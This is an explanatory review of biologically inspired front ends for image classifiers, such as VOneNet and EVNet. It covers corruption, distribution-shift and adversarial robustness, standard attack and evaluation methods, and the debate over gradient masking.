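# Biologically inspired front ends and neural-data training for robust vision models

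## What counts as robustness, and why look to the primate visual system for it?

Biologically inspired vision models are artificial neural networks with some feature modelled on the visual system of humans and other primates. They are usually used for object recognition, in which the network takes in the pixels of a photograph and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list. The category with the highest score is its answer. Engineers train such networks on labelled photographs, most often from ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 categories. Training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that set how strongly one unit drives the next) to lower a loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse. Many networks in this field are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position in the image.

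These networks do well on clean photographs that resemble their training set. But grain or fog can change their answers even when a person would still easily recognize the object, and so can pixel changes too faint for a person to see. Several research groups have tried to give machines whatever lets people handle these changes. Whether they have succeeded depends a good deal on the definition of robustness, and the literature uses at least three.

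### Corruptions, natural shifts and attacks

Corruption robustness is accuracy on images degraded by noise, blur, weather or digital artefacts, rather than by changes designed to fool the model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the usual test, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, from Gaussian noise and motion blur to snow and JPEG compression, each at five severities. Networks should not train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how they handle unfamiliar degradation. The score for each corruption type is a network's total error over the five severities divided by that of AlexNet, an early CNN. The mean corruption error is the average of these scores over the 15 types, expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

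ResNet-50, a common baseline network, scores 76.7, but it also makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how much each network's error rose between clean and corrupted images, ResNet-50 did no better than AlexNet.

The average can also hide trade-offs between corruptions. In an earlier draft, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) applied a denoising filter to the images before classification, and the mean corruption error rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They plausibly attribute this to the filter slightly smoothing images that had no noise, so that losses on other corruptions outweighed the gains on noise. Putting a fixed filter in front of a network is likely to produce similar trade-offs.

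A natural distribution shift involves no artificial degradation. The test images simply come from a different collection effort, or show their objects in other settings. ImageNetV2, for example, is a second test set that researchers gathered by repeating the original ImageNet procedure, and networks lose accuracy on it even though people do about equally well on both. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 204 models through 213 test conditions and found that a model's accuracy on the ordinary test set almost perfectly predicts its accuracy on ImageNetV2. A better model does better on both, and its improvement on the shifted set is no evidence of special robustness. They therefore defined effective robustness as the part that ordinary accuracy does not explain:

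$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model with the same acc₁. An intervention can raise ρ and still be useless if it lowers accuracy on both sets. So they also asked for relative robustness, the difference in shifted accuracy between a model with the intervention and the same model without it.

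Adversarial robustness concerns images that somebody has altered on purpose. Given an image x with correct label y and a classifier f, an adversarial perturbation is a change δ such that

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \leq \varepsilon$$

The norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change, and ε caps it. The two most common norms are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 steps on a 0–255 scale. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it thinly across many. Adversarial accuracy depends on both the norm and ε, so a figure can be interpreted only when both are stated.

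Corruption robustness is a model's average performance under degradations that aren't chosen to target it. Adversarial robustness is its performance under the worst change an attacker can tailor to it within a small size limit. A network can withstand nearly all random noise of a given size and still change its answer after a tiny step in one particular direction in pixel space. Natural shifts are different again, since a new camera angle or an odd background can change the pixels substantially.

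Measurements also show that the three kinds of robustness do not reliably occur together. Among the non-standard models that Taori and colleagues tested, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at only r = 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and at r = −0.05 with robustness to attacks. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and even that helped unevenly. The models date from 2020 or earlier, so the numbers are dated, but the method of comparison is still sound. More recently, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) examined cases where training images contain a misleading cue that the test images lack. Earlier work had found that making a network more robust to attacks makes it perform worse under such a shift, but the 2026 paper found that adversarial perturbations help in some regimes.

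### How researchers attack a network

To measure adversarial robustness one has to search for perturbations, and the answer is only as good as the search. The workhorse is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail. It is a white-box attack, meaning that it uses the model's own gradients. The gradient here gives, for every pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel changed slightly. Under an ℓ∞ limit the procedure runs as follows:

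1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel a small step in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If any pixel has now moved more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat, often for dozens of rounds.

A single large step without the repetition gives the older and weaker fast gradient sign method.

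The same search yields a defence. In adversarial training, the attack runs inside the training loop and the network learns from the perturbed images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer chooses the weights θ to solve the outer minimization. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because every training step includes an attack. It is also the standard to which any biological alternative is compared.

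Projected gradient descent can fail even when a network isn't robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a simple case. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a thousand leaves every answer the same, but it raises the network's confidence to practically 100%, and the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero. The attack then has no gradient to follow, so the network looks robust even though it is as fragile as before.

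Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks that need no manual tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that shorten their steps when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. A third white-box attack looks for the smallest change that flips the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that tries random changes and observes the outputs, without using gradients. An image counts as safe only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. It gave lower accuracy than the original papers had claimed for all but two models, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) treats AutoAttack as the de facto standard. Croce and Hein asked for it as a minimum test, a more modest claim that is probably the right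 one for unusual architectures.

This general problem is called gradient masking, in which a defence's gradients mislead the attack and make the model look more robust than it is. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one major conference and found that seven depended on gradient masking. They broke six of those completely and one partially. Some contained operations with no usable derivative, some added randomness that made a single gradient sample of little use to the attacker, and some used so many computation steps that the gradient vanished or exploded.

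This matters more than usual for models that imitate biology. Real neurons fire in all-or-none spikes, respond differently to the same image on different occasions, and saturate when the input is strong. A model that copies any of these properties can have unreliable gradients.

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs, such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one or a black-box attack beating a white-box one. Another is an attack that sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change. Such an attack should always succeed, because it can turn any image into any other.

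### A biological defence that did not hold

In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) took inspiration from dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs. An ordinary artificial unit adds up hundreds of weighted inputs, so an attacker can change the total a lot by changing each input slightly. Dendrites contain active, switch-like elements that limit how many inputs a neuron can add in this way. Nayebi and Ganguli added a training penalty instead of simulating dendrites. The penalty pushed units towards the flat, saturated ends of their response curves, where a small change in input should barely affect the output.

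The networks were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a one-step gradient attack that could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the full range. Three ordinary networks fell to between 0% and 6% accuracy. The saturated versions kept between 94% and 98%, better than adversarially trained networks, even though they were trained without adversarial images. Repeated attacks also mostly failed, in one case after 30 million iterations.

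Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017) argued in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* that the attack had failed because the gradients it relied on were almost all zero. In a saturated network they trained themselves, more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were about sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images every entry was zero, so the attack left those images unchanged. They then computed usable gradients on a copy of the network with slightly gentler response curves and tested the original network on the resulting images. Its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. In a second network with a different type of unit, accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%.

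Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code and said they could not be certain the same attack would break the original networks. They also rebuilt only the two simpler architectures, not the CNN, which had the best score. Still, it was now up to Nayebi and Ganguli to show that their networks were robust. They had presented 30 million failed iterations as a sign of strength, but these look like one of the symptoms Athalye and colleagues later listed, because a search with no fixed limit on the size of the change should eventually succeed.

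### From the retina to IT

Saturation was one guess about which property of the brain matters, but the visual system has many other candidates. The ventral stream supports object recognition in primates. It is a chain of cortical areas, V1, V2, V4 and IT, that receives input from the eye through the thalamus. The textbook account that follows is better established for the early stages than for the late ones.

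Light-sensitive cells in the retina convert the image into electrical signals. The retina's output cells then compare the light in a small patch with the light around it, so the signals leaving the eye carry mostly local contrast and much less absolute brightness. The retina samples the image densely at the fovea, the centre of gaze, and more sparsely towards the edge of vision. The lateral geniculate nucleus, part of the thalamus, adjusts the strength of these signals and passes them on in much the same form.

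V1, the primary visual cortex, is the first cortical stage of visual processing. Each neuron there has a receptive field, the small region of the image that can affect it, and responds best to an edge or grating of a particular orientation and width. Modellers describe this preference with a Gabor filter, an oriented and localised wave pattern. Simple cells are sensitive to the exact position of the edge, while complex cells tolerate small shifts. Neighbouring neurons also damp one another's responses, which limits their activity at high contrast.

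V2 appears to combine V1's outputs to represent corners, contours and texture statistics. V4 neurons respond to curved parts of outlines, colour and moderately complex shapes. In the inferior temporal cortex (IT), receptive fields are large, and the activity of a population of neurons encodes an object's identity despite changes in position, size and background. A simple weighted sum of IT responses can distinguish many object categories. Every cortical stage also has feedback connections, which most models in this field leave out.

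### Scoring a model against neurons

Neural predictivity is the usual way to judge how closely a network resembles the primate visual system. It measures how well the network's internal activity predicts recorded neural responses to images not used in the fitting.

An experimenter repeatedly shows an animal, typically a macaque, a set of images and records how strongly each neuron responds. A modeller runs the same images through the network and records the activity of the units in one layer. For each neuron, the modeller uses regression on part of the image set to find the weighted sum of model units that best matches the neuron's responses. Keeping these weights fixed, the modeller predicts the neuron's responses to the remaining images and correlates the predictions with the recorded responses.

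One correction remains. A neuron does not respond identically to the same picture twice, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. Researchers estimate the neuron's reliability by checking how well one half of the repetitions agrees with the other half, and a common correction divides by the square root of that:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathrm{corr}(\text{predicted}, \text{recorded})}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}}}$$

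With a raw correlation of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.64, the corrected score is 0.5/√0.64, or about 0.63. The score for the whole area is the median across neurons. Brain-Score, a public platform, collects such tests for V1, V2, V4 and IT, along with behavioural and engineering tests. Hoak and colleagues counted 106 benchmarks on it.

A high score is weaker evidence than it seems that a model resembles the brain. The regression can select and reweight units freely, so the score shows that the network contains the relevant information in a simple form, but the network may compute it quite differently from the brain. The held-out images also usually come from the same set as the images used for fitting. If they are all clean, the score doesn't measure whether the model and brain respond similarly to noise or adversarial perturbations.

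### The inference to test

This line of work is based on the idea that because primates recognise objects robustly, networks that process images more like primates do should also be more robust. Nayebi and Ganguli argue that if people cannot see the perturbations that fool a network, the network must be computing something very different from what the human visual system computes.

This argument could fail in at least two ways. First, people may owe their robustness more to years of varied visual experience than to any wiring we could copy, and the results of Taori and colleagues on training data fit that reading. Second, adversarial attacks don't test people and networks equally. A perturbation computed against a network and then shown to a person tests only whether the person shares that network's weakness. People may have other weaknesses that this test would miss, and nobody has run projected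 gradient descent on a human brain to look for them.

Researchers have tested this inference in three ways. The first is to build a model of one stage of the visual system into the network as its front end, the first processing stage. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations*, did this with a fixed model of V1, after finding that networks that matched V1 better also tended to resist attacks better. This approach requires the designer to know which properties of the stage matter. The second is to change how the network samples the image, so that it gets fine detail around a point of fixation and coarser information further out, as the eye does. The third leaves the architecture alone and adds a term to the training loss that pulls the network's activity towards recorded brain activity. The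 designer doesn't have to specify the useful properties in advance, but the recordings have to contain them, and they cover a small sample of neurons and images.

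## How does a simulated V1 change what a network learns, and how much does it help?

The standard example of a simulated V1 is the VOneBlock, which Dapello, Marques and colleagues used to replace the first block of an ordinary CNN, creating a hybrid they called a VOneNet. The VOneBlock's filters stay fixed, and the later layers learn from labeled ImageNet photographs as usual, without any adversarial or corrupted images.

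### From pixels to noisy responses

The block follows the linear-nonlinear-Poisson model, a classical description of V1 neurons. In this model, a neuron filters its patch of the image, a simple nonlinear function turns the result into an average firing rate, and the number of spikes varies randomly around that average.

The filtering stage has 512 channels. Each channel applies one Gabor filter across the whole image and produces a 56 × 56 map of responses. The weights of the filter are

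$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y}\exp\!\Big[-\frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{x'^2}{\sigma_x^2}+\frac{y'^2}{\sigma_y^2}\Big)\Big]\cos(2\pi f x'+\varphi)$$

Here x′ and y′ are pixel coordinates rotated to the filter's preferred orientation, so that x′ runs across the filter's stripes. The spatial frequency f is the number of stripe cycles per degree of visual angle, and the phase φ sets where the light and dark stripes fall. σx and σy set how far the pattern extends along x′ and y′.

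An ordinary CNN learns its first filters from the training images. Dapello and colleagues instead drew the orientations, frequencies and sizes of their filters at random from distributions that physiologists had measured in V1. These filters are more varied than those of a typical CNN. Their frequencies vary more than tenfold, and they need a window of 25 × 25 pixels, compared with 7 × 7 in ResNet50.

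Half of the channels imitate simple cells and half imitate complex cells. If r is the filter's response at a given phase, the outputs are

$$\text{simple}=\max(0,\,r_\varphi)\qquad \text{complex}=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(r_\varphi^2+r_{\varphi+90^\circ}^2\big)}$$

A simple cell passes on positive responses and sets negative ones to zero, an operation called rectification. A complex cell combines the responses of a quadrature pair, two filters that differ only by a quarter-cycle shift in their stripes. When an edge moves slightly, one response falls as the other rises, so the combined value hardly changes.

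The last fixed stage adds noise. In an awake monkey, a V1 neuron's spike count varies between presentations of the same image, with a variance about equal to its mean. The VOneBlock imitates this with Gaussian noise whose variance equals the unit's activation. The activations first have to be on the scale of real spike counts, so the block rescales them to match average V1 responses in a 25-millisecond window, adds the noise and scales them back. Su and Kempe (2022), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, list the default constants in the published code. With these, an activation z becomes

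$$\tilde z = z+\frac{\sqrt{0.35\,z+0.07}}{0.35}\,\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

A complex cell whose two filters respond with −0.6 and 0.8 outputs √(½(0.36 + 0.64)), or about 0.71. A simple cell with the first of these filters would output zero. On the spike scale, the complex cell's output is 0.35 × 0.71 + 0.07 ≈ 0.32 spikes, almost exactly the average V1 response that Dapello and colleagues used. The noise therefore has a variance of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.56 spikes. If the random draw is +0.2 spikes, the count rises to 0.52 and the unit's output, back on the network's scale, is about 1.3. On the next pass with the same image, the draw could easily be −0.3 spikes.

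The noise has a standard deviation of 1.6 on the network's scale, more than twice the signal. A single unit is therefore very unreliable, and later layers can get reliable information only by pooling many units. The pooling starts with a trained 1×1 convolution, which combines the 512 channels at each position into 64 weighted sums, the number of channels the rest of ResNet50 takes as input.

### An 18-point gain with two very different halves

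Dapello and colleagues compared the VOneNet version of ResNet50 with the ordinary network and with two networks trained to be robust. One was adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. The other was trained on restyled ImageNet photographs and on noise optimized to confuse it. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Version of ResNet50 | White-box attacks | Corruptions | Mean of the two | Clean images |
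|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4 | 38.8 | 27.6 | 75.6 |
| Adversarial training | 52.3 | 32.3 | 42.3 | 62.4 |
| Noise training | 17.3 | 52.6 | 34.9 | 74.1 |
| VOneNet | 51.1 | 40.0 | 45.6 | 71.7 |

The headline claim for the VOneNet was an accuracy gain of 18 percentage points over the ordinary network, from 27.6% to 45.6%. This is the average of a 34.7-point gain under attack and a 1.2-point gain on corrupted images. On clean images, the VOneNet is 3.9 points less accurate than the ordinary network.

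The VOneNet beats both adversarial training and noise training on the combined score because each of those defences does well on only one of the two tests. Adversarial training does slightly better than the VOneNet under attack but worse than the ordinary network on corruptions, while noise training barely helps against attacks. Noise training is still the better choice for someone who mainly expects grain and blur, since it beats the VOneNet by 12.6 points on corruptions and by 2.4 on clean images. However, the VOneNet needs no computationally demanding training procedure, and the V1 front end also made AlexNet and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the ventral stream, more robust to attacks.

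The attacks behind the large gain were very weak. The white-box column averages six versions of projected gradient descent, with two strengths under each of three norms. Under ℓ∞ the limits were 1/1020 and 1/255. The smaller limit is a quarter of one step on the 0–255 pixel scale, less than an ordinary image file can record. Dapello and colleagues had a sensible reason to use weak attacks, since stronger ones reduce the accuracy of every normally trained network to almost zero and leave no differences to compare. But this choice favours the VOneNet in the comparison with adversarial training. At 1/255 the VOneNet still classified about 30% of images correctly, against about 1% for the ordinary ResNet50. At 4/255, the limit used in adversarial training, the VOneNet's accuracy fell nearly to chance.

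The small overall gain on corrupted images combines large gains on some corruptions with large losses on others. Accuracy rose from 47.0% to 63.3% on pixelated images, from 26.1% to 35.7% on images blurred as if seen through rough glass, and by five to seven percentage points on the three kinds of noise. It fell from 43.6% to 30.1% on images with fog and from 38.8% to 28.5% on images with reduced contrast.

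The noise stage plausibly explains the losses. Fog and low contrast weaken the filters' responses, but the noise doesn't shrink in proportion. Halving the response of the complex cell above would reduce its noise by only about a fifth. When Dapello and colleagues retrained the network without noise, accuracy rose by 12 points in fog and 10 at low contrast, almost to the level of the ordinary ResNet50.

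### Removing one part at a time

That retrained network was one of six variants, each with one part of the VOneBlock removed or altered. The next table shows how much each variant's accuracy differed from the complete VOneNet's, in percentage points.

| Change to the VOneBlock | White-box attacks | Corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
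| No high-frequency filters | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No low-frequency filters | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Filter properties drawn uniformly | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

Without noise, the VOneNet's white-box accuracy is 20.5%, only about four points above the ordinary ResNet50. It scores 41.5% on corrupted images and 74.3% on clean ones, so it is a better choice than the version with noise when attacks aren't a concern. The V1 filters help a little with corruptions, and the noise provides nearly all the protection against attacks but slightly lowers corruption accuracy.

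The filters may still matter under attack. The noise works much better on top of V1-like filters than on top of learned ones, though it isn't obvious why. When Dapello and colleagues added the same noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet50, scaled to the same spike counts, the network got less than half of the VOneNet's total improvement on the combined score.

These ablations also complicate the project's premise that models that match V1 more closely are more resistant to attacks. The versions with and without noise predict V1 responses about equally well, but their white-box accuracy differs by 30 points. This makes sense if the predictivity score uses each neuron's average response over repeated presentations, because averaging cancels out the noise. It also means that the score barely reflects the noise, which provides most of the protection.

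### What the later layers learn from noise

Noise could protect a network merely by making the attacker's gradients unreliable. To measure how much of the effect came from this, Dapello and colleagues trained a VOneNet with noise, then turned the noise off both while computing the attack and while classifying the attacked images. The network kept more than half of its gain in white-box accuracy. Because the network was now deterministic, the remaining robustness had to come from the weights that the later layers had learned.

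During training, the later layers receive a different noisy version of the V1 response each time an image appears, always with the same label. The noise usually hides faint patterns in a few channels, so the layers can't lower the loss by relying on them. They have to use combinations of channels that remain informative despite the noise, and these are harder for a small adversarial change to alter. Adding noise to the pixels didn't have this effect, at least in the comparison's noise-trained network, which had 17.3% white-box accuracy.

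*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) measured how widely a network's responses to slightly perturbed copies of an image spread out at each layer, using 50 copies of each of 100 images. The spread grew from layer to layer in a VOneNet, as it does in an undefended network, but stayed roughly constant in an adversarially trained network, so small changes to the image remained small inside that network.

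The VOneNet's protection comes from its noise, which makes even a clean image produce a range of possible responses. The later layers have learned to give every response in that range the same label, and a weak attack leaves the response within it. This account also fits the limits of the defence, since a larger perturbation moves the response outside the range. More noise widens the range, but the ranges for different objects then start to overlap and accuracy on clean images falls.

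The noise probably doesn't have to be spike-like. Dapello, Feather and colleagues replaced spike-like noise with Gaussian noise of matched overall size and got similar clean and adversarial accuracy. Su and Kempe seem to have found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where a V1 network with Gaussian noise had almost no accuracy under projected gradient descent. But the largest standard deviation they tried after the V1 filters was 0.35, while by their formula the spike-like noise has a standard deviation of 0.76 even for a silent unit. The low accuracy may therefore be due more to the amount of noise than to its kind.

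### Do the filters have to follow the measurements?

Drawing the filter properties uniformly, rather than from the V1 measurements, lowered the original VOneNet's accuracy on corrupted images by 1.1 points and did not measurably change its accuracy under attack. Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) reached a much stronger conclusion in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*. They trained VOneNets based on ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, on Tiny ImageNet, which has 64 × 64 pixel images in 200 categories. They drew one version's filter properties from the biological distributions and the other's uniformly and independently from the same range. Neither version had the noise stage, so any difference had to come from the filters. The uniform version was 8.72% less accurate on corrupted images than the biological one.

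That percentage is relative. Averaged over the 15 corruption types, the biological version classified about 23.9% of images correctly and the uniform version about 21.8%, a gap of 2.1 points. The original experiment's loss of 1.1 points is just under 3% in relative terms. The newer effect is therefore about twice as large in points and three times as large in relative terms, partly because accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was so low. An ordinary ResNet18 with no front end scored about 22.1%, so the biological version beat it by under two points and the uniform version did slightly worse.

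Consistent results strengthen the comparison. Over four training runs of each version, the biological one did better than the uniform one on all 15 corruptions and on clean images (56.6% against 55.7%), though some of the gaps are tiny. Barbulescu and colleagues argue that biological sampling does more than blur the input, citing the clean-image result and the similar numbers of high-frequency filters in both versions.

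It is harder to explain why the gap grew between the two experiments, because the dataset, network, noise and frequency range all changed at once. The original VOneBlock stopped at 5.6 cycles per degree, while the Tiny ImageNet version went up to 11.3, so uniform sampling could produce more filters of kinds that are rare in V1. Removing the noise may also have widened the gap, since strong noise could mask some of the differences between two sets of filters. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), which places a model of earlier visual processing in front of the VOneBlock, also leaves out the noise on Tiny ImageNet, so this has become a common setting for corruption work.

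Barbulescu and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They estimated how much each group of filters influenced the next layer by multiplying the number of filters in the group, their average response and the size of the weights that the next layer gave them. In the uniform version, a group tuned to very fine detail had an outsized influence. The biological version had no filters of that kind, because in V1 a neuron's preferred frequency is related to the size of its receptive field. The next layer learned similar weights for the filters that the two versions shared.

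This suggests that uniform sampling does harm by including some bad filters. If so, a designer without V1 recordings might do just as well by leaving those filters out. The experiment does show that the choice of Gabor filters matters, but a comparison with one alternative doesn't justify the word "necessary".

### Does the robustness survive better attacks?

The largest gain for VOneNets is in robustness to adversarial attack, and this result also most needs checking, because defences that add randomness have a poor record. Dapello and colleagues knew this, so they computed the attack gradients through the VOneBlock, all the way back to the pixels. They used a Gaussian approximation partly because real spike counts are whole numbers, which would have blocked the gradient. They also wrote the noise as a random draw multiplied by a known standard deviation, so that the gradient could pass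 through it. Because a single noise draw gives an unreliable gradient, they averaged the gradient over ten draws before each step of the attack.

They then checked for signs of gradient masking, and the results were reassuring. Accuracy fell steadily to zero as the attack's limit grew, and many small steps worked better than one large one. These checks came from Carlini and colleagues (2019), who also insist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that attacks be adapted to the particular defence, and consider tests with attacks that ignore the defence "of very limited utility".

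Not everybody was convinced. NeurIPS (2020), the conference that accepted the paper, published its four reviews. The first reviewer pointed out that dozens of papers had claimed robustness and later turned out to be wrong, and called the evidence for this one largely lacking. The complaints were specific:

- Projected gradient descent was the only attack.
- Its steps were small enough to get stuck.
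- With so much noise, ten gradient samples might be too few.

Another reviewer had the same worry about the gradient estimates. A third suspected that the noise caused the adversarial gain and the filters caused the corruption gain. The ablations show roughly this pattern when the two scores are considered separately.

Dapello and colleagues responded with stronger attacks. On 500 images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255, they tried larger steps and averaged up to 128 gradients. Accuracy fell from about 29% to 26%, still far above the ordinary ResNet50's 0.8%. Running the attack for up to 1,000 steps lowered it by another half a percentage point. They also switched off the noise and tried a different white-box attack, which searches along the boundary between two answers. Accuracy was nearly the same as under projected gradient descent. The first reviewer then supported publication but remained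 "somewhat skeptical" and still wanted an explanation of why the block should work.

These controls make a crude failure like the zero gradients of Nayebi and Ganguli's saturated networks unlikely, but they can't rule out a subtler one. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a front end that, like the VOneBlock, is fully differentiable. A 50-step attack with five restarts lowered the accuracy of networks with this front end by only a few per cent, yet an attack adapted to it succeeded almost every time. A differentiable network can therefore withstand a many-step gradient attack without being robust, though this doesn't show that VOneNets have the same problem.

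Hoak and colleagues gave a more direct warning in 2025. They wanted to include seven VOne models in their comparison of brain-likeness and robustness, but dropped them all because AutoAttack would not run on them. They attributed this to "gradient alteration or masking" and suggested that earlier results may have overestimated the models' robustness. Their ℓ∞ limits went no higher than 1/255, so the missing results are in the range where VOneNets are supposed to do well.

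But a failed run produces no accuracy figure and no adversarial images. Demonstrating gradient masking requires finding adversarial images that the attack missed, as Brendel and Bethge did for the saturated networks. The attack may also have failed because a VOneNet can give two different answers to the same image, while parts of AutoAttack are designed for networks that always give the same answer. When Croce and Hein tested randomized defences, they averaged the results over five runs and found that one of AutoAttack's four attacks is unsuitable for such defences. The failure is therefore little more than a good reason to test VOneNets again with a suitable attack.

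Su and Kempe had already run AutoAttack on a VOneNet. They used the published VOneBlock code with a small three-layer CNN on CIFAR-10. They turned on AutoAttack's gradient averaging and set the ℓ∞ limit to the usual 8/255. Their version of projected gradient descent also averaged ten gradients per step.

| Network | Clean images | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 front end with noise | 58.7 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
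| V1 front end without noise | 64.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 58.1 | 31.5 | 26.2 |

A model is only as robust as its accuracy under the most successful attack. For the V1 network, that is 9.5%, slightly below the 10% it would get by giving the same answer for every image. This result came from the simpler attack, which lowered the V1 network's accuracy more than AutoAttack did. AutoAttack is normally the stronger of the two, as it was against the adversarially trained network, and Su and Kempe don't explain the reversal. Comparing only the AutoAttack column therefore makes the V1 network look slightly more robust than the adversarially trained one.

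Su and Kempe still call the robustness slight but genuine, since the same network's accuracy under attack drops to about zero without noise. That seems fair, though the test isn't a clean replication because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, the network behind the VOneBlock was tiny, and the attack limit was eight times the largest ℓ∞ limit in the main ImageNet results. The test doesn't show how well the original ImageNet models would withstand an adaptive attack by outside researchers at 1/255. Su and Kempe also replaced the V1 filters with a standard set of wavelets, which use no neural measurements, and added plain Gaussian noise. The best version kept about 25% accuracy under projected gradient descent, more than twice that of the V1 model, but classified only 46% of clean images correctly.

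## Which other retinal and cortical filters help?

The VOneBlock applies its V1 filters directly to pixels, although real V1 neurons receive signals that the retina and thalamus have already processed. Early Vision Networks (EVNets) put a fixed model of that processing in front of the VOneBlock. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* introduced EVNets in 2024 and tested them on small corrupted images. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) revised the design in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* and tested it on ImageNet, adding attacks and distribution shifts.

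### The stage before V1

The added block first imitates light adaptation by expressing each pixel x relative to an average brightness x̄:

$$x_{\text{LA}}=\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\bar{x}}$$

If the average is 0.5, a pixel with the value 0.6 becomes 0.2. If the light then dims by half, the average falls to 0.25 and the pixel to 0.3, but the result is still 0.2. The 2024 version averages over a neighbourhood around the pixel. Piper and colleagues average over the whole image, because their parameter search kept widening the neighbourhood until it covered nearly all of it.

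Next comes a difference-of-Gaussians filter, the standard model of how a retinal cell compares a small patch with its surroundings:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{r_c^2}\Big)-\frac{k_s}{k_c}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{r_s^2}\Big)$$

Here x and y are positions relative to the filter's centre, r_c is the radius of the central region, r_s is the larger radius of the surround, and k_s/k_c is the peak strength of the surround relative to the centre. Light in the centre raises the response and light in the surround lowers it.

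The block has four channels. Three imitate parvocellular cells, which have small receptive fields and compare colours (red with green, green with red, and blue with yellow). The fourth imitates magnocellular cells, which have larger receptive fields and are insensitive to colour. The block also divides responses by the local contrast, though the 2024 version does this only in the magnocellular channel. Each Gabor filter in the VOneBlock then takes its input from one of the four channels.

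On Tiny ImageNet, a plain ResNet18 classified 22.0% of corrupted images correctly, averaged over the 15 corruption types. The V1 block raised this to 24.3%, the retinal block to 24.7%, and the two together to 26.0%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 58.0% to 55.7% with both blocks. The network with both blocks did better than the plain one on all 15 corruptions, though the gain on elastic distortion was only 0.2 points.

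The 2025 version adds noise to both blocks and sets the retinal parameters to match six response properties that physiologists measured in the thalamus. The next table gives its ImageNet accuracy in per cent. PRIME, a data augmentation method, trains the network on randomly transformed photographs.

| Network | Clean images | Corruptions | White-box attacks | Distribution shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
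| ResNet50 | 75.4 | 39.1 | 8.3 | 33.3 |
| VOneNet | 72.9 | 40.4 | 26.1 | 37.1 |
| EVNet | 70.4 | 41.9 | 28.3 | 38.1 |
| ResNet50 with PRIME | 76.0 | 52.6 | 14.3 | 42.8 |
| VOneNet with PRIME | 74.0 | 53.4 | 28.7 | 44.3 |
| EVNet with PRIME | 72.0 | 53.2 | 30.7 | 44.2 |

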